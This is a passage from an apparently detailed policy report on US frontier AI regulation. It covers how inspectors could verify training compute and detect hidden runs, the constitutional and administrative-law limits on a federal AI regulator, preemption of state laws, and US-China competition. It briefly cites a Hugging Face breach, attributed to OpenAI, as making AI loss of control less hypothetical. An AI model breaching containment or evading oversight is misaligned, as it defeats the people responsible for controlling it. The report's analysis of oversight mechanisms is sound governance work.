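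If the same fractions applied to a site with 100,000 chips, undeclared work would reach 10^26 operations in about 28 days at 0.41 of capacity and in more than six months at 0.059. The study gave no limit for a whole site, where cooling and other equipment would add to the uncertainty. So a power meter may help to show that training is under way, but it can't yet confirm a developer's compute total.

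### Accounting for chip-hours

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method similar to a financial audit. The operator records what every chip did, and the inspector verifies as much of the record as possible. The inspector then works out whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a prohibited training run.

At 40% utilization, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. A site with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours in a year, so the inspector would have to verify about 92% of them to rule out a hidden run of that size. For a run of 10^25 operations, the inspector would have to verify more than 99%. A site with 1,000 chips has fewer than 9 million chip-hours in a year, too few to complete a 10^26 run in that time even if the inspector verified none of them.

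The records come from the operator, so the inspector has to test them against something else. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a hash, a short code calculated from data, for everything that enters or leaves a data center. The codes don't reveal the data. If the inspector later asked about a particular day, the operator would have to show that the declared work matched the codes. So far this is only a design.

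### Re-running a sample of the work

An inspector can also repeat part of a declared run. Developers regularly save copies of the weights during training. The inspector starts from one copy, trains for a few steps with the same code and data, and checks that the result matches the next copy. If the inspector repeats a random share *p* of the steps and the developer falsified *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is:

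1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With a 1% sample and 300 false steps, that is 95%.

In practice, two identical runs seldom give exactly the same numbers, because chips can add numbers in a different order each time and round them slightly differently. *OVIG* (2026) describes exact repetition as hard in training optimized for speed, and proposes a test that tolerates small differences. *OPEN-1B* (2026) presents a small language model whose training anyone can repeat exactly, step by step, but its core calculations were several times slower than usual.

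More recent results are better. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports exactly repeating 300 training steps of a 14-billion-parameter model. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, record a fingerprint of the weights at every step and repeat a random sample of steps. This added at most 19% to the training time of a 2-billion-parameter model. If the cost of a $140 million run rose by the same share, the increase would be about $27 million, which a large developer could afford.

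Frontier models are much larger than any of these, and training them takes thousands of chips. Re-running also confirms only the work a developer declared, not how the other chips were used, so an inspector would need chip-hour accounting as well.

### Counting inside the chip

The most direct method would have each chip count its own operations and sign the total with a key that the operator could not read. Nvidia's H100 already counts operations, but Ansari considers its counters the weakest option against a dishonest operator, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, they would come into general use between mid-2032 and 2035, so a threshold law passed next year would have to work without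 them for at least five years.

### Evaluators, inspectors and employees

Ansari judges that physical inspections are possible now, but they take a lot of labor and cannot monitor continuously. An evaluator who works inside the company can ask an engineer why a cluster was busy in March, then compare the answer with the job records and the electricity bill. This check requires full access, which Mowshowitz says evaluators still lack.

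*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators have no independent way to learn which models a company uses only internally. State laws fill part of this gap. New York's RAISE Act requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and renew it every two years. California requires regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, but has no registration like New York's.

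California also requires large developers to let employees report concerns anonymously, and to give monthly updates on their investigations. But those reports go to the company, which is little help if its managers ordered the violation. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective, because they have strong precedents and can help verify many kinds of claims. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends secure, anonymous channels for reporting secret AI projects. The FRONTIER Act's confidential channel would be open to the public, including employees, but an undeclared training run might not count as a safety incident, though the sponsors could add it to the list of such incidents.

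The EU gives officials more power to follow up on a tip. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), they can inspect premises without notice, demand documents and, under certain conditions, read source code. EU law also protects whistleblowers who report violations of the AI Act.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Chip registries and site power meters reveal little that a competitor could use. Job records are more sensitive, because a rival could infer from a sudden rise in chip-hours that a new model is coming. Cloud reports could also expose customers who have nothing to do with frontier AI, such as a hospital training a model on scans. Requiring reports only on customers who use more than 10^25 operations would exclude nearly all of these unrelated customers.

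Re-running work can expose a developer's code, data and weights, which are its most valuable secrets. An agency could re-run the work on the developer's premises so that the weights never left. Liu and Sharma's method would let outsiders check a certificate without learning how the developer trained the model. Romney's bill required the new office to set procedures for protecting proprietary information, but did not specify any.

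Detailed power readings could be nearly as sensitive as the files an inspector has agreed not to open. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and weights, and even to reconstruct users' text. But Gargiulo and Kulp's own program worked almost as well when they kept only one in every 256 measurements, so an inspector could collect much less detail.

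### Penalties and what they can deter

A fine deters a company only if it expects to be caught. The expected cost is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. Romney's bill set fines of up to $1 million a day, or $90 million for a 90-day violation. With an even chance of being caught, the expected cost of that violation is at most $45 million. A 10^26 run costs at least about $140 million, so a company ready to spend that much might treat the fine as another expense. Losing the right to sell the model would cost far more, and executives who risk prison have a reason to obey however rich their company is.

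Large companies also find it hard to keep secrets. Suppose 200 employees know about an illegal run and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%. Colleagues influence each other, so the real chance could be lower. But AI companies have staff who take the risks of AI seriously, and some have resigned in protest or publicly endorsed a ban.

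A US agency could expect to find an unreported site with 100,000 chips, an undeclared flagship model or a reported compute total that was several times too low, because all of these leave invoices, electricity contracts and many witnesses. If a company released a covered model without filing the required report, the release would reveal the violation.

Small errors near a threshold would be much harder to prove, because honest estimates of the same run can differ by as much. An agency would also struggle to tell what a company was using a model for. To enforce Amodei's waiting period, for example, it would have to detect that a company was using a new model to help build its successor. But a model writing training code uses power in much the same way as one answering customers, so officials would have to rely on job records and what employees told them.

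Sanders and Casar's pause would be the hardest to enforce. A site with 1,000 chips could exceed the pause's compute limit in under ten months, and a student working alone could break the ban on fine-tuning with a few rented chips. Without a tip, an agency would find such cases mostly by luck. In practice, the ban on fine-tuning would restrain hardly anyone outside large companies, where colleagues might report a violation.

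## Constitutional and administrative law limits

A developer can challenge a new federal AI law in court, and so can a state whose own law it displaces. Congress can answer most of the likely objections by drafting the law carefully. But it can no longer give an AI regulator much independence from the president, and it would struggle to stop researchers from publishing their work.

### Whether existing law could support a compute cap

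An agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, and two recent Supreme Court decisions make it harder for an agency to claim new powers under old statutes. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political importance. The Environmental Protection Agency had used its authority over power plant emissions to push electricity generation away from coal, and the Court held that the Clean Air Act did not clearly permit this. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court ended a 40-year practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide what a statute means, though an agency's reasoning can still persuade them.

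A cap on training compute would almost certainly count as a major question. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) found no statute that would let an agency restrict frontier models in general. The Defense Production Act, which Biden used for his reporting rule, comes closest. It lets the president put defense orders ahead of other contracts, stop people from hoarding scarce materials, and demand information from industry. Mark and Scher think that, on a generous reading, it might also let the president make cloud providers serve government-vetted customers first. But Congress wrote the act to secure supplies for national defense, and a cap would restrict supply.

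Export law is also a poor basis for a compute cap, because it covers foreign users and foreign employees and offers no obvious way to limit a training run by Americans in Texas. Even the June order against Anthropic rested on authority that *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called "potentially legally questionable". A president could perhaps require reports on large training runs without a new statute, as Biden did, but capping them would require one.

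Sanders and Casar's bill sets its own limit of 10^25 operations, so a challenger could not claim that officials had made it up. The other bills have gaps that matter more after *Loper Bright*. For example, S. 2938 leaves unclear whether testing must finish before a model is released. If the energy secretary delayed a release for six months because he read the bill as requiring this, a judge would not have to defer to his reading.

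The FRONTIER Act has a similar gap. It requires the under secretary to make rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but this phrase appears in a list of rules about private assessors. A developer could argue that it gives the under secretary no power to make developers fix problems, especially since the bill sets no fine for ignoring an assessor's advice. Bullock noted the same weakness in the June draft and warned that courts have been skeptical of agencies that stretch broad rulemaking powers. Congress could close the gap by adding one sentence that requires developers to make the fixes.

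### Rulemaking and the pace of releases

Notice and comment and White House review both slow federal rulemaking. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews important rules before the agency proposes them and again before it issues them in final form. Each review can take 90 days. The public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and up to 180 on a complex rule.

Two full White House reviews and a 30-day comment period would take 210 days, not counting the time to write the rule or answer the comments. The FRONTIER Act allows 180 days for everything. A deadline that short may imply Congress wants the agency to skip the White House review, but the bill should make that explicit. The agency may also need separate approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act for the forms it sends to companies. Mark and Scher give a total of 208 days for that process, though the steps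 they list add up to 268. Some of this could overlap with the rulemaking.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on June 26 and GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 69 days apart. A rule with a 60-day comment period could spend 240 days in review and comment alone, enough time for OpenAI to release three more models at that pace.

A rule requiring developers to protect their models' weights from theft can last for years, but a list of passing scores on particular tests could be out of date by the time it takes effect. The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this problem by having private assessors propose their own tests and a method for keeping them current. The Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to update its own standards. It could still approve or refuse an individual model without notice and comment, because a decision about one model is not a rule.

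Agencies can also skip notice and comment for "good cause", such as an emergency. A 2012 survey by the Government Accountability Office found that agencies had issued about a third of rules without advance notice. Courts read the exception narrowly, and their rulings are hard to predict. Judges accepted a good cause claim for a 2003 rule, issued more than a year after the September 11 attacks, on revoking the certificates of pilots who posed a security risk. But a district court rejected one for the mask requirement on public transportation during the COVID-19 pandemic.

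After the Hugging Face breach, an agency would have had a good argument for immediately issuing a rule on containing models during tests. Its argument for issuing the FRONTIER Act's initial rules immediately would be weaker, since Congress would have given it a deadline and told it to take comments.

Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI licensing from White House review and from notice and comment. Dropping the review would save the most time. Dropping public comment altogether seems unwise, because outside engineers can catch mistakes that officials miss, such as a compute threshold of 260 operations. Congress could instead let urgent rules take effect at once, then require the agency to take comments and issue a final version within a year.

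A rule that went through every step can still fail in court if it is "arbitrary and capricious". Under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, a 1983 decision about car safety, a rule is arbitrary and capricious if the agency ignores an important part of the problem or gives an explanation that contradicts its evidence. The FRONTIER Act requires the under secretary to consider improvements in algorithms, so a rule that raised the bill's threshold to 10^27 operations without addressing them would probably be struck down.

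### An independent AI commission after *Trump v. Slaughter*

For most of the past century, Congress could make a regulator partly independent by putting several commissioners in charge and letting the president fire them only for a stated cause, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this for the Federal Trade Commission in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). In March 2025 Trump fired the commission's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging wrongdoing, and told them that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

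In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided 6 to 3 on June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Federal Trade Commission members' protection against removal without cause and overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who answers to the voters and so must be able to remove anyone who exercises that power for him. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the Constitution has no clause about removal and that the ruling upset more than a century of practice.

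An AI commission that wrote binding rules, licensed models or sued developers would exercise executive power. Congress could still create one and reserve seats for both parties, but the president could probably fire any member at any time. The president could then replace a commissioner who refused to approve a favored company's model, if the Senate confirmed the nominee.

The Federal Reserve is an exception because the Court sees it as a successor to the national banks of the early republic, and an AI regulator has no comparable history. The same day, the Court voted 5 to 4 to uphold an order keeping Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook in office while her lawsuit continues, Ballotpedia reported.

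The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says Congress can still require Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members for any decision, or a supermajority vote. On a commission with three members from the president's party and two from the other, a four-vote rule would require at least one vote from the minority.

But if the president fired both minority members and left their seats empty, the commission could not decide anything. Under a law like Sanders and Casar's, that would stop every new release, because developers would need approval. If the law instead let developers release models unless officials objected, nobody could object. A president could therefore use the same tactic to block AI releases or to deregulate them, depending on how Congress wrote the law.

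The head of a body that only tests models or investigates accidents might keep some protection from removal, because the body would take no action against private parties. The Court left room for agencies that exercise "no part of the executive power". That is an argument for separating CAISI's testing from enforcement and letting the president remove the testing body's director only for cause. The director's protection would still be uncertain, and so would the staff's. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor, noted in the ABA Journal that the ruling made no exception for civil service protections, although other precedents still support them.

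*Slaughter* changes little for the main bills, because they already put their regulators under the president. Opponents could challenge the appointment of the FRONTIER Act's under secretary on a different ground, since the Constitution requires Senate confirmation for top officials and the bill lets the commerce secretary make the appointment alone. That challenge would probably fail as long as the secretary can supervise and fire the under secretary. Congress could remove the doubt by requiring Senate confirmation.

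### Code, weights and publication as speech

The First Amendment forbids laws that abridge freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which block speech before it happens, such as a requirement to get a license before publishing. Opponents of AI licensing can cite the encryption cases of the 1990s, when US law treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a license to export it, and posting it online counted as export.

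Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project, wanted to publish its human-readable source code. A federal court in California ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and an appeals court ruled for him in 1999. The appeals decision never became binding precedent, because the court withdrew it for a rehearing and the government then loosened its encryption rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but told judges to consider what the code does as well as what it communicates.

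Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write in readable languages and discuss with each other, but probably not weights, because people don't use trillions of numbers to explain ideas. Weights are more like object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which the appeals court in Bernstein's case left out of its ruling. The text a model produces is probably protected as the speech of the person using it, partly because the First Amendment also covers the right to receive information. A developer could use this last point to defend weights too, since restricting a model's weights also restricts what people can write with it.

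Defenders of regulation reply that training and deploying a model are conduct rather than speech. This argument is strongest for a compute cap, which limits the number of operations regardless of the model's output. Courts would probably consider the cap content-neutral and uphold it if it were substantially related to an important government interest. They have accepted highway safety and energy conservation as important interests. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink newspapers used, so a developer might argue that limiting a speaker's materials can also violate the First Amendment. But that tax singled out the press, while a compute cap would apply to any large model.

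Requiring approval before release is harder to defend, because testers judge a model partly by what it writes. If a regulator refused a model because it gives instructions for making a pathogen, a court might call the rule content-based. The government would then have to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. It won with that kind of argument in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), when the Court upheld a ban on teaching terrorist groups even peaceful ways to resolve conflicts, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher expect judges to accept the danger of biological weapons more readily than the danger of loss of control, though OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face has since made loss of control less hypothetical.

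A licensing system that affects speech also needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government must bear the burden of justifying a refusal. S. 2938 sets no deadline for its tests, so they could fail the requirement for prompt decisions. While a provisional order is in force, section 8 of the House text of the FRONTIER Act allows claims that "this section", or the secretary's structure or authority, violates the Constitution. It is unclear whether that includes a claim that a particular order violated a developer's right to free speech. The sponsors could fix this by adding the words "or any order under it".

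The FRONTIER Act also compels speech by requiring developers to publish reports on their models' risks. In 2024 an appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A developer could cite that case against the Act, but test results are more like ordinary product safety information than opinions on a political controversy.

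Research papers have the best claim to First Amendment protection. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government failed to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read the case as allowing the government to block publication only if it threatens "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979 a district judge did stop The Progressive magazine from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

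None of the main bills would censor research papers. But Barnett thinks a lasting ceiling on compute would probably require restricting research into better training methods. Such restrictions would raise a First Amendment problem. The government could more easily stop a company from training a very large model than stop a professor from explaining how to train the same model with a tenth of the compute.

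### Due process, destruction and dissolution

The Fifth Amendment requires due process before the government takes someone's liberty or property. Due process usually means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. Courts weigh what the person stands to lose, the chance of a mistake and the government's need to act. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had to hold a hearing on whether an uninsured driver might be at fault for an accident before suspending the driver's license. An AI company would have at least as strong an interest in keeping its charter.

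In an emergency, the government can act first and hold a hearing later. The Supreme Court allowed Chicago to seize and destroy spoiled food on that basis in 1908. Section 8's provisional orders therefore seem likely to survive a due process challenge, since a company that requests a hearing would get a decision within 30 days. Revoking a charter without a hearing would be harder to justify, because the Department of Artificial Intelligence could shut down a dangerous model immediately and still hold a hearing before deciding whether to revoke the company's charter.

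In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people have a right to a jury trial when the government seeks to fine them for securities fraud. Romney's bill, which let officials fine companies without going to court, would be vulnerable to a similar challenge if reintroduced unchanged. The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this problem because federal or state attorneys general would have to sue.

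A criminal law must also tell people clearly enough what it forbids. Sanders and Casar's pause is fairly clear, since a developer can calculate whether a training run will exceed 10^25 operations. Their ban on superintelligence is so vague that it is doubtful whether even GPT-6 Astra would be legal. Limiting prison terms to reckless decision-makers helps, but without published cutoff scores, prosecutors would still have to show what a careful person would have known.

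The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay for property it takes for public use. Mark and Scher note that developers might be entitled to compensation for their investment in a restricted model, but do not analyze the question. A company would have a serious claim, possibly for billions of dollars, if the department destroyed a model that had been legal when the company trained it, but would be unlikely to receive payment for a model it trained in violation of a ban.

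To defend destroying a model without compensation, the government could cite *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), in which the Supreme Court let Virginia order cedar trees destroyed without paying for them because they carried a disease that harmed apple trees. The precedent would help most if officials could show that the model was dangerous, rather than simply above a compute threshold. Banning the sale of a model would be easier to defend than destroying it, because courts tolerate large losses when the government regulates commercial products.

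S. 2938 would make developers hand over weights and code, which are trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property, but ruled that a company had no takings claim if it submitted them knowing how the government could use them. The Energy Department should therefore publish its rules for protecting and sharing weights and code before it collects any.

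Courts have broken up companies under federal law, including Standard Oil in 1911, but its successor companies stayed in business. The "corporate death penalty" would end the business altogether. The Constitution also forbids excessive fines, including forfeitures grossly out of proportion to the offense. A court might accept the forfeiture of all the assets used to build a superintelligence in secret, but it would be much less likely to accept the same penalty for a reckless training run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations that caused no harm during the pause.

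### What happens to state laws

Congress can preempt state laws, or displace them with federal law, so the dispute is mostly about whether it should. The June draft would have blocked states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. Bullock expected courts to look at a law's practical effect as well as its label. The Supreme Court did this in 2012 when it struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses. On Bullock's reading, the draft would have displaced a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps many laws on children's chatbots.

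The FRONTIER Act is much narrower. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, all concerning catastrophic risk: disclosure, outside audits and approvals, and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws they have in mind. States would keep laws that apply to businesses generally, rules for people and companies that use AI, protections for children, and control over their own purchases of AI.

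The sponsors evidently mean to displace existing laws, but the word "new" could let California argue that the clause doesn't cover obligations in force since January 2026. The clause also doesn't clearly forbid a state from banning all training above 10^26 operations, because a ban would not require any disclosure, audit, approval or incident report. A court might still strike down such a ban for conflicting with the federal system.

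The FRONTIER Act's preemption has no end date, while the June draft's would have expired after three years. If the federal office never got enough staff, states could not fill the gap until Congress changed the law. State attorneys general could sue to enforce the federal rules, but their suits would be put on hold if the US attorney general sued over the same violations.

Many state officials oppose federal preemption of state AI laws. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) described state lawmakers as "on edge" over the June draft. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, had already opposed the Federal Communications Commission's attempts to preempt state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to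 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a larger bill, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest US labor federation, also opposed the June draft. In a statement published by MeriTalk, she said that restricting states as they try to keep workers safe was "not acceptable". Her objection applies less to the FRONTIER Act, which leaves regulation of employers' use of AI to the states.

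Supporters of preemption argue that a developer trains one model for the whole country, so 50 sets of rules would add cost without much safety. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) promises to prevent such a "patchwork". At present the patchwork is small, because the transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois are nearly identical. AI companies are divided on preemption. OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws in March 2025, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly opposed the proposed ten-year ban on them that June.

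Bullock thought the June draft would do more harm than good as written, but would accept preemption limited to the subjects that a strong federal law covers. The FRONTIER Act comes close to that arrangement.

The Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung (2026) notes that Trump issued an executive order on a national AI framework in December 2025, a month after demanding a single federal standard. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, but the Justice Department can challenge state laws in court. Jung reports that when the department joined a case against Colorado's AI law, the state agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and a court blocked the law three days later. Colorado then replaced the law with a milder one.

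Trahan's November outline would make the federal law a minimum standard, so states could keep stricter rules. That would meet the states' main objection, but developers would lose the single rulebook the sponsors promised them in July.

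## What a national limit does when other countries keep training

A US law cannot stop a developer in China from training a larger model. The main objection to a US limit is therefore that it would slow American companies but not Chinese ones, so someone would still build the dangerous systems and the US would have less influence over them. Amodei accepts part of this objection. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes him as writing that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead".

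Whether he is right depends on how far behind China is, how much its developers rely on American models and chips, and whether American companies could escape a limit by moving abroad.

### How long the lead would last

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites Epoch AI's estimate that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests the gap could grow to nine months. On an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. The gap looks much smaller when people compare answers side by side. But hacking ability matters more here, and *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that American and British government testers found an earlier model, Kimi K3, well behind the latest US models at hacking.

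How long a lead lasts depends on how much a limit slows American developers. If they advance at a fraction *s* of China's pace, a lead of *L* months lasts:

*L* ÷ (1 − *s*) months

The table applies this to a complete pause, to development at half speed and to the earlier example of Amodei's 60-day waiting period.

| Limit on US developers | US pace as a share of China's | A 6.5-month lead lasts | A 9-month lead lasts |
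| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete pause | 0% | 6.5 months | 9 months |
| Half speed | 50% | 13 months | 18 months |
| 60-day wait, if a successor would otherwise take 90 days | 86% | 46 months | 63 months |
| 60-day wait, if a successor would otherwise take 30 days | 40% | 11 months | 15 months |

The objection is strong against Sanders and Casar's pause, which could last years if the new department started slowly. It is weak against a waiting period at today's pace or a law that mainly requires tests and reports. The last row is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes Chinese models speed up research as much as the better American ones do.

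### Copying American models

China's pace also depends partly on America's, which the table doesn't account for. In September the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of models such as Claude and GPT. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said many AI companies use distillation, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

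IFP estimates that the US has about 16 times as much computing power for training, which by itself would imply a 13-month lead. Heffernan reports that, in IFP's analysis, distillation cuts that lead by about half, to 6.5 months. The "half" is a rough figure because converting compute into months is uncertain.

If Chinese developers rely on copying American models, a US pause would slow China too. They could catch up with the American models already on sale, but pulling ahead would be harder because they would have no better models to copy. But a compute limit would also lose the US much of its advantage in chips, because American companies could not use them for larger training runs.

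### Chips made, bought, smuggled and rented

China has computing power equal to about 4.6 million Nvidia H100s, the leading chip of 2023, according to the IFP study described in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. In April, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reported two independent estimates of about 2.8 million. China has added chips since then, but much of the difference may come from guesses about smuggling and foreign rentals.

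Either total is easily enough for a training run above the thresholds in the US bills, since a run of 10^26 operations would use only about 2% of the larger total for a month. The shortage limits how many large runs and experiments Chinese developers can carry out, and how many customers they can serve.

China's largest sites are also far smaller than the largest US ones. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Epoch AI estimated in November that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

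Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). But Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites estimates that Huawei's best chip is about half as powerful as Nvidia's H100, and that only 26% of the chips made at China's main factory work, compared with 90% at TSMC in Taiwan. Epoch AI expects all the chips Huawei makes this year to provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's, with memory chips as the main bottleneck.

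Chinese companies use Huawei's AI chips commercially. In December, DeepSeek said Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Serving live traffic is inference, which is easier to move to new chips than a large training run. Huawei plans to release a training chip in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule.

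China still gets much of its computing power from American-designed chips, which IFP expects to supply about 65% of its total in 2027. Some of these chips arrive legally. Records released by a House committee show that the Commerce Department approved exports of 879,868 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026). The records do not show how many reached China, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping its H200, the most advanced chip it could sell there.

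Other chips arrive illegally, and nobody outside the trade knows how many. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate on December 3 that he now believes smuggling is happening (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*).

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad without importing them. IFP counts about a million H100-equivalents of foreign cloud capacity this year and expects 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Since November 19, a Commerce Department rule has required licenses for certain chip shipments to overseas data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. An operator can also need a license to start serving such customers with chips it already has (Kasanmascheff 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Tighter access has reportedly led Zhipu, which makes GLM, to delay its releases.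 This is some evidence that the controls work, although the delays may have other causes.

### The chip provisions in the defense bill

Congress may tighten the controls this month through the annual defense bill, which has passed every year for half a century. On December 3 Senator Tim Scott became the last of the required committee leaders to approve adding three measures, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*:

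- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, as Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports.
- The Chip Security Act would require security mechanisms on exported chips, so that officials could tell which country a chip was in.
- The Match Act would restrict chipmaking equipment and press allied countries' suppliers to follow the same rules.

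None is law yet. Last year Nvidia and the White House got Congress to drop a similar measure from the defense bill.

In the Townhall article, a former congressman argues that controls like these could backfire. In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising the fact. He thinks chip controls have already helped Huawei in the same way.

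The comparison has some merit, but Beijing was also pushing its companies toward domestic chips. Chinese regulators have told new state-funded data centers to use only domestic chips. Advanced chips are also harder to replace than satellite parts, since only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

### Whether companies could move

No American AI company has left to escape a limit on training, because there has never been one. A company could move its headquarters on paper fairly quickly, but it would still need chips, power and engineers. Renting foreign data centers for training would be easier than moving the whole company. The new rules on Chinese customers have reportedly left spare capacity in Asia that an American developer could rent.

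Congress could close most of this gap by applying a limit to American companies and their affiliates wherever they train. It could also refuse chip exports to countries that host prohibited training runs. Neither measure would stop a foreign company with its own chips, though the US could bar that company from the American market.

Researchers can move more easily than data centers. Qian cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 of them still worked at US institutions. Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much and have fewer chips for experiments. But those researchers stayed while the US offered the most advanced work in the field. A long ban would remove part of that attraction, so the study is better evidence that researchers would stay through a short delay than through a permanent ban.

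### Spending the lead and lengthening it

One reply to the objection is that a lead is useful only if developers use the extra time it gives them. If American developers are seven months ahead, they can take several extra months to test and align their models and still be first. A law could require all of them to do this, so no company would lose customers to a less careful American rival.

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but the estimates above put the US lead at only six to nine months, so he wants to lengthen it by restricting chips. Anthropic argues that tighter controls on chips and distillation could give democracies a commanding lead by 2028. Scher and Thiergart add that if export controls and security around model weights were strong enough, the US could control frontier development through domestic rules alone, at least for a while. Security matters as much as chip controls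 because a thief who copied the weights of the best American model could erase the lead in a day.

Qian argues that people overstate the threat from China's electricity, data and returning scientists, since none of these could make up for a lack of chips before a slowdown ended. She also asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Without a figure, "get ahead first" can justify postponing limits forever. Supporters of export controls could answer her by naming the lead at which they would accept a slowdown and how long the slowdown should last.

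### How Washington and Beijing answered

Trump rejected the September calls to slow down because, he said, "Whoever wins AI, wins" (The Straits Times, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Sacks told the companies to slow down on their own if their unreleased models frightened them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

Beijing objected mainly to the chip restrictions in Amodei's essay. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for cooperation. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry took the essay as proof that the US sought "technological hegemony in AI". China's security chief, Chen Yixin, separately warned that powerful American models endangered his country's infrastructure. Neither the Chinese nor the US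 government offered to slow its own developers.

Before meeting Xi Jinping in Washington, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Xi said only that AI must stay under human control. After the meeting, Trump told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes" because it led by at least a year (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). If he is right about the lead, the US has more room to slow down than the independent estimates suggest.

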